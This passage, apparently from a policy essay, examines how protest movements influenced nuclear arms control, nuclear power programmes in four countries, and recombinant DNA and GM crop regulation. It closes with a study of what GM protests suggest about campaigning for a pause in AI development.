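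Wittner thinks that leaving the disarmament movement out of a history of nuclear restraint is like leaving the civil rights movement out of a history of civil rights laws. He finds three waves of protest, in the late 1940s, around 1960 and in the early 1980s, and connects each with a change in government policy.

At the Wilson Center event, the historian David Patterson agreed with the broad argument but considered the movement one of several important factors. He thought most leaders were already fairly pragmatic about nuclear weapons. Riveles said he and his colleagues had responded to the movement daily, but as rivals for public opinion who had plenty of room to act. The beleaguered officials in Wittner's book didn't match his experience.

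In *How to Save the World*, the sociologist Meyer writes that campaigns like these three waves usually grow when experts are divided and those losing the argument inside government turn to the public for help. If policy then moves back towards arms control, those experts may deserve some of the credit that the protesters receive. Meyer still believes the movements mattered, though they won far less than they asked for. He argues that the campaign of the early 1980s pushed Reagan back to arms control, and that this gave Gorbachev leverage to continue his reforms.

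Meyer also distrusts officials' memoirs, because leaders prefer to take the credit themselves. That makes the admissions Wittner collected more informative, especially the grudging ones. Bundy's tribute to world opinion is weaker evidence than Eisenhower's complaint, because an adviser who had helped negotiate a treaty might want to say that the whole world had wanted it.

The reduction in nuclear arsenals is harder for Wittner to explain. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. Most of the reduction came after the Cold War, when hardly anyone was marching. He can reply that governments remembered the marches. In 1989 several West European governments resisted new short-range missiles because they feared more protests, and the US secretary of state, James Baker, wrote in his memoirs that "we were losing the battle for public opinion". But those governments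 feared protests over new missiles in their own countries, which doesn't explain why Russia and the United States dismantled thousands of warheads.

### The nuclear taboo

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, attributes some of this to a "nuclear taboo", a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. A country may also hold back from fear of retaliation, so the taboo is distinct from the record of non-use. She looks for evidence of the belief in how leaders talk, in treaties and in military policy.

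In the 1950s some American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary ones, though the line between nuclear and conventional weapons looks natural now. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo against using nuclear weapons to the grassroots movement, the UN and countries without nuclear weapons, while allowing that Cold War politics played a part. Leaders may instead have stopped thinking of nuclear weapons as ordinary because nuclear war was too dangerous, or because a ban on all nuclear weapons is easier to agree on than a ban on only large ones. Tannenwald replies that the taboo started to form before the superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s, and that the US government opposed it.

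The belief seems to have affected decisions in wars where fear of retaliation was weaker. Bundy recalled that no president could have expected Americans to support him if he had used the bomb in Vietnam. It is hard to know how much this mattered compared with doubts that nuclear weapons would have been useful there.

A taboo on using nuclear weapons needs no inspectors, because the whole world would know if someone broke it. It does much less to stop secret weapons programs. Tannenwald notes that the taboo doesn't forbid governments to own the bomb or prepare to use it.

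### What campaigners could put into a treaty

| Stage | International control, 1945–46 | Test ban, 1954–63 | Freeze campaign and missile treaty, 1979–87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Scientists and public alarm after Hiroshima | Campaigners against fallout | Forsberg's campaign and West European protesters |
| Decision | Truman in principle; no Soviet agreement | Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British government | Reagan and Gorbachev |
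| Content | Oppenheimer's consultants, then Baruch | Officials, covering the tests that alarmed people most | Officials, starting from an offer meant to calm protest |
| Enforcement | None | Each side's own detection equipment | Inspectors from each side |
| Time | 16 months from Hiroshima to failure | 9 years from Bravo | 8 years from Forsberg's proposal, though no freeze followed |

Campaigners had most influence over the content of policy when they wanted something to stop. Meyer observes that movements form around demands short enough for a placard, and "no more tests" is one. Missile ceilings and inspection schedules were too complicated for a placard, and negotiators settled them using secret information that campaigners didn't have. The freeze was meant to solve this problem with a demand that sounded just as simple, "stop where you are". But someone still had to decide whether a new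 missile counted as a replacement for an old one, and Reagan's allies helped decide that in the House resolution.

Testing remained the campaigners' best issue. In 1992, after years of demonstrations at the Nevada test site, Congress halted American underground tests for nine months, restricted them after that and required negotiations for a complete ban. Wittner credits disarmament groups with pushing sympathetic members of Congress to act and, the following year, with holding President Clinton to his promise of a treaty. Governments signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. US ratification needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which rejected the treaty in 1999, when the groups that had fought for it were much smaller.

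## Nuclear power in France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States

In the early 1970s France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States were planning to build many more nuclear power stations, mostly with similar reactors, and in each country a movement formed to stop them. Ten years later France was building its reactors nearly on schedule, while American companies were abandoning plants they had spent billions of dollars on. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt thought the countries' political systems explained much of the difference.

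### Openness and strength

In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) compared how open the four countries' political systems were to demands from outside and how well their governments could carry out their policies.

Honda (1997), in *Political Process Approach*, lists the factors in each dimension. A system is more open if many parties and groups can voice demands, the legislature is independent of the executive, interest groups compete for influence instead of a few big ones bargaining with the state, and politicians can build coalitions around new demands. A government is stronger if its administration is centralised, it controls much of the economy and the courts depend on it. Independent courts therefore count as a weakness, because they can block a government's decisions.

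Each country falls into a different cell, with different predictions about what opponents of nuclear power would do and what they would get:

| | Open to outside demands | Closed to outside demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong at carrying out policy** | Sweden: opponents work within the system and gain both access and policy changes | France: opponents confront the state and gain little of either |
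| **Weak at carrying out policy** | United States: opponents work within the system and gain access but few policy changes | West Germany: opponents confront the state and gain little of either |

Kitschelt also expected movements in the closed systems to turn against the system itself, for example by founding green parties.

He calculated the average delay, as of 1984, for nuclear plants originally due between 1976 and 1980. French plants were 16 months late and Swedish ones 26, while West German plants were 56 months late and American ones 86. The two weak states had by far the longest delays, although he had predicted few policy changes in either. The delays are compatible with that prediction because opponents in a weak state could obstruct the old policy without being strong enough to win a new one.

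With only one country in each of the four cells, it is hard to be sure that these two dimensions explain the different outcomes. Kitschelt considered one rival explanation, that governments protect nuclear power when they lack a strong domestic energy industry. It fits France and the United States, but West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries and retreated from nuclear power anyway. Honda calls the scheme overly simplistic because it treats each system as fixed and can't explain why a movement in the same country grows, shrinks or changes its tactics. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, later studied 18 countries and found that institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, divisions among elites and how achievable the movement's goals were. Which mattered most depended on the movement's demands.

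### The United States and Sweden

American opponents of nuclear power could press their case in many places. In 1971 they won a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland because the Atomic Energy Commission had not properly considered environmental effects, as a new law required. Congress later replaced the commission with a regulator that had no duty to promote nuclear power. It also abolished the single committee that had overseen the industry, and by 1977 more than a dozen committees had some influence over it. The states controlled land use and electricity prices, and six of them stopped approving new reactors. Land use and electricity prices also matter in the current local opposition to data centres.

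In *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, Delmas and Heiman (2001) argue that all this made investors doubt whether the government would keep its promises to the industry. A utility spends most of the money for a reactor years before it sells any electricity. If it borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest, it would owe almost $2 billion after a seven-year delay. It also had to persuade a state commission that the spending had been prudent. Louisiana's commission decided in hindsight that $1.4 billion spent on the River Bend plant was imprudent because a coal plant would have been cheaper.

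Opponents rarely had to win outright. Kitschelt found no case in the United States or West Germany in which an appeals court had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. But American utilities ordered only 15 reactors after 1974, compared with 231 up to then, and they cancelled 134 between 1970 and 1989. Opponents were not responsible for all the cancellations, since electricity demand was also growing more slowly than the utilities had expected and many no longer needed the plants.

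Swedish opponents worked mainly through parties and elections. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes Sweden as one of the few countries that handled the dispute within the traditional political process. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the main parties agreed to hold a referendum. In March 1980 voters chose among three options, all of which would eventually end nuclear power. About 39% wanted to close the country's six working reactors within ten years and start no others. About 58% chose one of two options that let Sweden complete twelve reactors and use them before phasing out nuclear power.

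Sweden's parliament then set 2010 as the date for closing all the country's nuclear reactors. In 2010, ten of the twelve were still running, and Parliament voted to let companies replace them. In 1986, Kitschelt reasonably regarded Sweden as the country where opponents of nuclear power had changed policy most. However, the promise they had won did not bind later parliaments, and one eventually broke it.

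### The Messmer plan

The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, and France imported nearly all of its oil. On 6 March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced on television that the country would turn to nuclear power for its electricity. Under the Messmer plan, France began building 18 reactors of 900 megawatts each in 1974 and 1975, and all were running by 1985.

Very few people had made this decision. The main organisations were Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned utility, and the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state's nuclear research agency. Both had members on an advisory commission called PEON, alongside other officials and company representatives. This was close to what Evans called embedded autonomy, although the French state also owned the utility that bought the reactors. Delmas and Heiman report that the National Assembly didn't consider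 the programme until May 1975, 14 months after Messmer's announcement, and then held only a perfunctory debate.

The government could move so quickly partly because it had already settled a dispute over which reactor design to use. In 1969 President Georges Pompidou abandoned a French design that used natural uranium, and the manufacturer Framatome then licensed an American design from Westinghouse. In 1975 the state gave Framatome a monopoly on building reactors, and EDF ordered them in large batches of nearly identical units. American utilities chose among four suppliers and about a dozen engineering firms, so their plants varied widely.

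The public was much less committed than the officials. Support for nuclear power fell from 74% in 1974 to 47% in 1978. In the summer of 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on Creys-Malville, near Lyon, where EDF and its partners were building Superphénix, a reactor meant to produce more plutonium than it used. Riot police stopped them with grenades. One protester died and about a hundred people were injured, but construction continued.

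Opponents also went to court. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* finds considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France in the 1970s, as in West Germany and the United States, though the French opponents were unable to stop the programme. Delmas and Heiman say that French activists knew they would lose and began few cases, if any, but they seem to be wrong about the number of cases.

Opponents did stop a planned nuclear plant at Plogoff, on the western tip of Brittany. When the legally required public inquiry opened there in early 1980, the local council refused to take part, so officials displayed the plans in vans guarded by riot police. Residents fought the police for six weeks. François Mitterrand, the Socialist candidate for president, promised to drop the plant, and did so after winning the election of May 1981.

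But his government continued most of the programme it had inherited. It allowed local referendums on new plants, but Kitschelt notes that regional bodies could overrule the results, and that the government and EDF threatened uncooperative regions with economic hardship. Plogoff's residents had been unusually determined, and lucky that an election came a year later. Superphénix, which by then had a long record of breakdowns, also closed after the Greens joined a coalition government in 1997. France still completed 58 reactors of the American type.

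### Opinion after the decision

A planner might say that the French public came to accept nuclear power once it saw the reactors working. Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* offers some evidence for a less flattering version of this account. It compares the nuclear share of electricity that eight European countries planned in 1974 with the share they had in 1988. France had planned 68% and reached 70%. West Germany had planned 47% and reached 34%, while Denmark had planned 23% and built no nuclear power plants.

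In 1978 opponents of nuclear power led supporters by two percentage points in France, while supporters led by three points in Denmark. By 1987 supporters led by three points in France and opponents led by 49 points in Denmark. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that public opinion mostly followed the success or failure of opposition to nuclear power instead of causing it. When people saw no chance of stopping nuclear power, they no longer regarded it as a problem.

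Italy fits this explanation less well. Supporters of nuclear power led by 24 points in 1978, but opponents led by 46 points in 1987, and the government gave up nuclear power after a referendum that November. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 had probably changed many Italians' minds before the policy changed.

Governments could also influence how people interpreted an accident. After Chernobyl, French authorities said that the radioactive cloud had not affected France, and no major party contradicted them. On the German side of a bridge over the Rhine, officials told children not to play on the grass and lettuces stayed in the ground, while officials on the French side declared very similar lettuces harmless. The German federal government was reassuring too, but it couldn't stop states and towns from closing playgrounds and banning vegetables. The French figures show why polls can be misleading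 as a measure of public support for a government's technology policy, since a government that had suppressed the argument would get much the same numbers as one that had won it.

### What the French reactors cost

In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) used little-known public records to work out what EDF had paid, and found that the cost of building a reactor had risen substantially even after adjusting for inflation. He called this "negative learning by doing". The French approach should have made reactors cheaper, since the same firms built the same designs repeatedly and opponents could seldom delay them. Grubler agreed that centralised decisions, standard designs and stable rules had made construction quick.

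France's Court of Auditors published its own figures for construction costs in 2012, which show a smaller rise. For *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected data on 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs had risen much less in many countries than in the United States and had fallen in some, and they concluded that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive. All three worked with the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power. The institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls negative learning "an extraordinary claim" because people don't normally get worse at a task by repeating it.

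In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler 2016), Grubler and two colleagues objected that the new study ignored problems with the French data and used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest as if each plant had been built in one night. The objection about interest matters more for the United States, where interest on delayed plants was a large part of the cost, than for France, where construction was quick.

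This dispute affects how much blame American protesters deserve for high costs. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* shows that American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident took up to 17 years to build and cost up to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars and excluding interest, while French costs rose less. If costs rose even in France, where protest caused little delay, then some of the American increase probably had other causes too. Lawsuits and changing safety rules could still explain much of the gap between the two countries, though the lack of standard designs must account for some of it.

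### From Wyhl to the last German reactor

In February 1975 people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in a wine-growing area of south-west Germany. Police removed them after two days, but a few days later a much larger crowd retook the site, and some stayed for months. French activists from across the Rhine, who had been protesting for longer, took part. The courts first halted construction and then, in 1982, allowed it, but by then the state government no longer wanted to fight for the plant, and it was never built.

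The federal system helped West German opponents of nuclear power, because the states issued the licences. After Chernobyl, the Social Democratic government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license a finished breeder reactor at Kalkar. In Bavaria, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel at Wackersdorf less than a month before the accident. The power companies abandoned the plant in 1989 and sent their used fuel to France instead.

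The movement also changed the parties. Some of its members helped found the Greens, who entered the federal parliament in 1983, and in 1986 the Social Democrats called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. When the two parties formed a government in 1998, they negotiated a gradual phase-out with the power companies and made it law in 2002. Kitschelt was right that a closed system would push the movement towards changing the system. He expected the same in France, but the French Greens had a harder time, mainly because France elects its National Assembly by majority in single-member districts. Germany gives a party with more than 5% of the vote a proportionate share of the seats.

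Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down. Two weeks later her party lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which includes Wyhl, to a coalition led by the Greens. That summer Parliament voted to keep eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine by the end of 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government let the last three run for a few extra months, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

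When Merkel made her decision in 2011, she faced voters whom the movement had been persuading for 36 years and a rival party ready to take their votes. No strike or occupation forced the decision, so it could be called direction from above, but France faced the same news from Japan and kept its reactors. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* argues that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is enough to change nuclear policy, and the German opponents needed allies in government to turn their demands into law.

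| Stage | French programme | German phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Officials and EDF, after the rise in oil prices | Local opponents, then the Greens, helped by Chernobyl and Fukushima |
| Decision | Messmer's government | Social Democrats and Greens in 2000–02; Merkel's government in 2011 |
| Content | EDF, the CEA and PEON | Ministers and power companies in 2000–02; ministers and Parliament in 2011 |
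| Enforcement | State-owned EDF built the plants | The law ended each reactor's right to operate |
| Time | 11 years from the plan to completion of its first 18 reactors | 48 years from Wyhl to the last closure |

### What the phase-out cost

Burning coal also kills people, but less visibly than a reactor accident. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) uses hourly power plant records to estimate how Germany would have produced its electricity if the reactors it closed after Fukushima had kept running. It finds that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, about 1,100 a year according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020).

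Those figures imply a value of nearly $8 million for each death. Someone could object that air pollution mostly kills old people, and that counting lost years of life would give a much lower total. Jarvis and his co-authors also lowered their estimate before publication. In their final version (2022), the cost is €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

Supporters of the phase-out can also argue that the law of 2002 would have closed many of these reactors anyway, so Merkel's decision in 2011 may have brought some of the harm forward without being the original cause. Germany might also have built wind and solar power more slowly if it had kept its reactors, in which case the comparison makes the phase-out look worse than it was. And nobody can calculate the chance of a disastrous accident with much confidence, because there have been so few. Jarvis and colleagues considered accidents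 and nuclear waste, and found that even the largest estimates of what Germany had saved were far below $12 billion. The margin is narrower at €3 billion, but they still concluded in 2022 that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk to think the closures worthwhile.

I find these objections good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but not to think that closing reactors before coal plants saved lives.

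Germany could have kept its reactors for another decade and closed coal plants instead, but no movement as large as the anti-nuclear movement had spent 36 years demanding that. People near a reactor knew what they were afraid of, whereas hardly anyone who died from coal smoke could have known which power station was responsible.

French officials don't deserve much credit for foresight here either. Their reactors replaced oil and coal and so presumably saved many lives, but Messmer's government chose them to reduce France's dependence on imported oil.

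## Recombinant DNA research and genetically modified crops

In 1973 biologists in California joined genes from different organisms and got bacteria to copy them. The technique, called recombinant DNA, led within a few years to human insulin made by bacteria, and later to genetically modified (GM) crops. Scientists wrote the first rules for the laboratory work. In Europe, the rules for GM crops changed after officials had approved some of the crops, because much of the public didn't want to eat them. The science is much the same in both cases, so politics probably explains most of the difference, though people also tend to care more about what they eat than about laboratory work.

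### A pause that scientists called themselves

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg postponed the experiment after a biologist at another laboratory telephoned to object. Donald Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, for most of the dispute that followed, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

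By 1973 new enzymes had made it much easier to join pieces of DNA. In a July 1974 letter, Berg and a small group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. The first would make bacteria newly resistant to antibiotics or newly able to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* adds that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work had caused much of the alarm, also signed the letter.

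No government ordered this pause, but scientists seem to have kept to it. This was easier because the field was small and hardly anyone had a product to sell yet. Most of the researchers also depended on the same few funders and journals, which would probably have disapproved of anyone who ignored the pause.

In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned them that if they couldn't agree there was nobody else to turn to. They spent much of three days arguing about each other's specialities. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described how courts might treat a scientist whose experiment made someone ill, and one of them suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined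 to settle the matter themselves. Asilomar is the standard example of experts regulating their own work, and they did so partly to keep the government from doing it.

The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement that would let most work resume, with precautions that matched the risk, and temporarily forbid a few experiments. Only four or five people voted against it. One was James Watson, who had signed the original letter and now wanted the restrictions lifted. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

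Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, argued in an open letter to the Asilomar meeting that molecular biologists could not regulate recombinant DNA research wisely by themselves and that the public had to take part. Participants never formally discussed the letter. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars of science have long criticised Asilomar as insular self-regulation.

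### The NIH guidelines and the bills in Congress

The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, which required riskier experiments to use more secure laboratories and weaker organisms. They ranked laboratories from P1, an ordinary room where researchers worked carefully, to P4, a sealed facility like those for the deadliest germs. A P3 laboratory had restricted access and drew air inwards to keep germs from drifting out. The guidelines also ranked the organisms. An "EK2" strain of *E. coli*, for example, was so weakened that it had very little chance of surviving outside the laboratory.

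The NIH could enforce these rules by withdrawing grants, a serious threat to universities but not to companies that had never received one. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, several of which would have closed this gap. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the work wherever it took place. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against it. They also had better evidence than had been available at Asilomar, because a meeting of specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, that summer had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. Kennedy abandoned his bill in September, and Congress passed none of the others.

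The NIH kept its rules largely intact until the end of 1978, then relaxed them in stages until most experiments needed no special permission. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, since the scientists had restricted the work while they knew little about it and could easily correct the restrictions later. But the people who judged the new evidence also wanted to do the experiments. They turned out to be right that the work was safe, but they would have had the same reasons to play down the evidence if it had been more worrying.

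### The citizens' board in Cambridge

While the NIH was finishing its guidelines, Harvard University was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The university advertised a public meeting about the building in a newspaper's classifieds, mentioning animal cells and viruses but not recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), the dispute reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, when his secretary noticed a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* in June 1976. Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

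Vellucci held crowded hearings that summer. He wanted to know why anyone would do such work in one of the country's most densely populated cities, and where the laboratory's waste would go. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also set up a board to study the risks.

In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained why he had chosen residents, among them a structural engineer, a nun, a public health nurse and a former mayor. He had rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had started among scientists, and he doubted he could find experts who hadn't already taken a side. He had also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the rest.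 The residents he chose were not all as neutral as he implied. Scheffler says that one of them, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, was aligned with Science for the People.

The board had no laboratory, but it could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for building plans and safety reports. After about four months it recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. In February 1977 Mayor Vellucci proposed a total ban instead. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that when the ban failed, Vellucci joined a unanimous vote for the board's proposals but filed an affidavit saying he still opposed the research.

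The conditions were surprisingly technical for a board with no research scientists. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required an EK2 strain or better for every P3 experiment and banned experiments that required stricter containment than P3 and EK2. Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to check whether any were living in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses. Each institution's safety committee needed a member from the community. The city could fine violators $200 a day or close the laboratory.

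The Harvard Crimson quoted praise for the board's work from two biologists, Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, and George Wald, who opposed it. Wald's praise is better evidence of the board's quality, since the board had just recommended the research he was against. But Baltimore complained to MIT that the city forbade experiments the NIH would allow. The episode is evidence that people without training can contribute to technical rules. However, these nine people studied the subject for months and could question experts, which most voters can't do. They also started from guidelines that scientists had written.

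Enforcement soon lapsed. By 1979 the city's oversight committee had lost so many members that it couldn't legally function. When the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory in 1980, officials discovered that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. Instead of keeping quiet, Biogen helped the city revive them. The company wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and one of its executives preferred a city where "the battle […] has been fought" to neighbours that might still ban the work. In 1981 the council voted 8–1 to extend the rules to private firms, and The Harvard Crimson reported that the firms would have to share the cost of enforcement.

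Another company, the Genetics Institute, learned the same lesson after choosing a site in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. It faced 200 sceptical residents and a possible ban there, moved to Boston, met more opposition, and finally settled in Cambridge in 1982. By then Vellucci had recognised that biotechnology firms paid taxes. He privately told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted him to come.

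Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict ordinance created a business-friendly environment and anchored the industry in Cambridge. Much of that must be due to the universities, since Biogen is unlikely to have come for the regulations alone. Companies in California sought towns with lenient rules, and the industry thrived there too. Still, about ninety communities around Boston had their own rules by 2024, and the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world grew among them. So strict local rules at least didn't drive the industry away.

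### GM crops under existing American law

The US government decided early on that GM crops needed no new law. In 1986 the Reagan White House divided their regulation among existing agencies. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a new plant might become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate plants that made their own insecticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat food from GM plants much like any other food, with no special label, and invited companies to consult it before selling such food.

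Companies influenced this, but the public had very little to do with it. Monsanto, which later sold most of the world's GM seed, had asked the government for some regulation because it thought official approval would reassure people. By 1996 American farmers were planting soybeans that could survive Monsanto's weedkiller and maize that poisoned the insects that ate it.

In 1990, European governments agreed on a law specifically for genetically modified organisms that required companies to get approval before planting or selling them. Campaigners, including the German Greens, had been raising doubts since the 1980s. But most people had barely heard of the technology, and the first approvals attracted little notice.

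### Why Europe changed its mind

On 20 March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably died from eating beef infected with "mad cow disease". Ministers had said for years that British beef was safe. Two weeks later European officials approved Monsanto's genetically modified (GM) soybeans and asked the public to accept another official assurance of safety, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. The first shipments arrived that autumn. American traders had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones, and soya goes into a large share of processed food, so shoppers could not practically avoid them. Greenpeace activists tried to block the ships. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, and newspapers filled with stories about tampering with nature.

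Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Consumers had little reason to accept even a small risk, because the new crops saved farmers trouble but gave shoppers almost no benefit they could notice.

Environmental groups led the campaign, but consumer organisations, churches and farmers joined it. In January 1998 French farmers led by José Bové broke into a store and ruined a stock of GM maize seed. Elsewhere, activists pulled up experimental crops, often at night and without telling the press, to make the trials too expensive to run. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though by then companies also had less reason to test crops they might never be able to sell.

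Supermarkets responded to public pressure before most governments did. Some British chains had been selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée since 1996. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well, so shoppers did not always object to genetic modification. But a retailer risked little by dropping GM ingredients, and it could lose customers to a competitor that dropped them first. The British chain Iceland removed them from its own products in March 1998, and by the spring of 1999 the other big British supermarkets and several European food manufacturers had followed. Farmers with official permission to grow a GM crop might now be unable to find a buyer for it.

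Governments had meanwhile learned how much they could do to obstruct GM crops. In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant maize although most member states opposed it. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize within weeks. The last new approval came in 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block any more until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. These five countries could deny an approval the majority it needed in the Council, where the member governments vote. The Commission could still have approved crops on its own authority, as it had with the maize, but it had seen Austria and Luxembourg respond to that approval with bans.

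No law established this moratorium. It ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn under new rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina had by then taken the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether GM food was safe. The three countries had won, but supermarkets still had no reason to stock food that their customers didn't want. In 2018 European farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

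| Stage | NIH guidelines | Cambridge ordinance | EU moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Molecular biologists | Dissenting scientists, then Vellucci | Environmental groups, helped by mad cow disease |
| Decision | Scientists at Asilomar, then the NIH | City council | National governments |
| Content | NIH committee, mostly of biomedical researchers | Citizens' board, building on the NIH guidelines | Governments and the Commission |
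| Enforcement | Threat of losing grants | City committee, which soon lapsed | Governments' votes and supermarkets' refusal to buy |
| Time | 2 years from the scientists' letter | 8 months from the newspaper story | Under 3 years from the first shipments |

### Safety and control of the food supply

The obvious objection is that Europeans were wrong about GM crops. In 2010 the Commission summarised 25 years of EU-funded research and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventional ones. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion in 2016 about the safety of eating them. If popular pressure produced a rule that the evidence didn't support, that should worry people who want the public to govern AI.

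The evidence on environmental effects was more mixed. Large British trials found in 2003 that fields of weedkiller-resistant beet and oilseed rape supported fewer weeds and insects than ordinary fields, though fields of resistant maize supported more. These results gave governments a reason to regulate how farmers used particular crops, but not to stop approving genetically modified crops altogether.

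Campaigners can reply that safety was only one of their complaints, and studies of rats cannot refute the others. Companies patented GM seeds and forbade farmers to save them for the next year, and three firms held roughly half the market. Some of the crops also tied farmers to a weedkiller from the same company. Traders who mixed GM and conventional soybeans had taken a choice away from shoppers.

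I find the reply convincing as a defence of labels, but much less so as a defence of the moratorium. Labels restored shoppers' choice. A freeze on approvals did little about patents or concentrated ownership, and long, expensive approvals tend to favour the largest companies, as Peltzman would have predicted. Europe also went on importing millions of tonnes of GM soybeans for animal feed. Campaigners' frequent talk of "Frankenfoods" also makes me doubt that control of the food supply was the main issue.

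The scientists at Asilomar had also feared dangers that never appeared. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge their decision by what people learned afterwards, and shoppers in 1996 deserve some of the same allowance. They had more evidence than the scientists had in 1975, but it came from officials who had just been wrong about the safety of beef. The two cases differed more in what happened later. The NIH started to relax its rules within three years, while in 2015 the EU made it easier for countries to ban GM crops for reasons unrelated to safety, and most of them did. Molecular biologists had good reason to follow the new evidence and push for looser rules, but few European voters or supermarkets had any reason to reopen the question.

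### Harrison's study of GM protests and an AI pause

In 2023 Charlie Harrison studied whether protests could get the United States to pause AI development unilaterally within about five years, using the European campaign against GM crops as his main guide. During a summer programme of the Existential Risk Alliance, he spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and about ten on research into social movements in general. He also surveyed six expert historians. He says he is less confident about the lessons for AI. He discloses that he has taken part in several AI protests and has tried to limit the effect of this on his conclusions.

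He chose GM crops because they had no disaster comparable to a reactor meltdown. Europeans turned against them after events that didn't show the crops were harmful, and he infers that an AI movement might not need a catastrophe either. A strike by AI researchers or a wave of redundancies might be enough. He also found no protest against GM crops in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, so small groups can apparently achieve a lot when the press is interested and much of the public already agrees with them.

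Harrison concluded that a pause in AI development was possible but would be hard to win soon, mainly because protesters lacked political allies. The campaigners against GM crops had Greens and other sympathisers in several national governments, but he found no governing party that wanted to pause AI. He advised protesters to talk about injustice more than the probability of extinction, to work with artists whose livelihoods AI threatened, and to leave chip factories alone.

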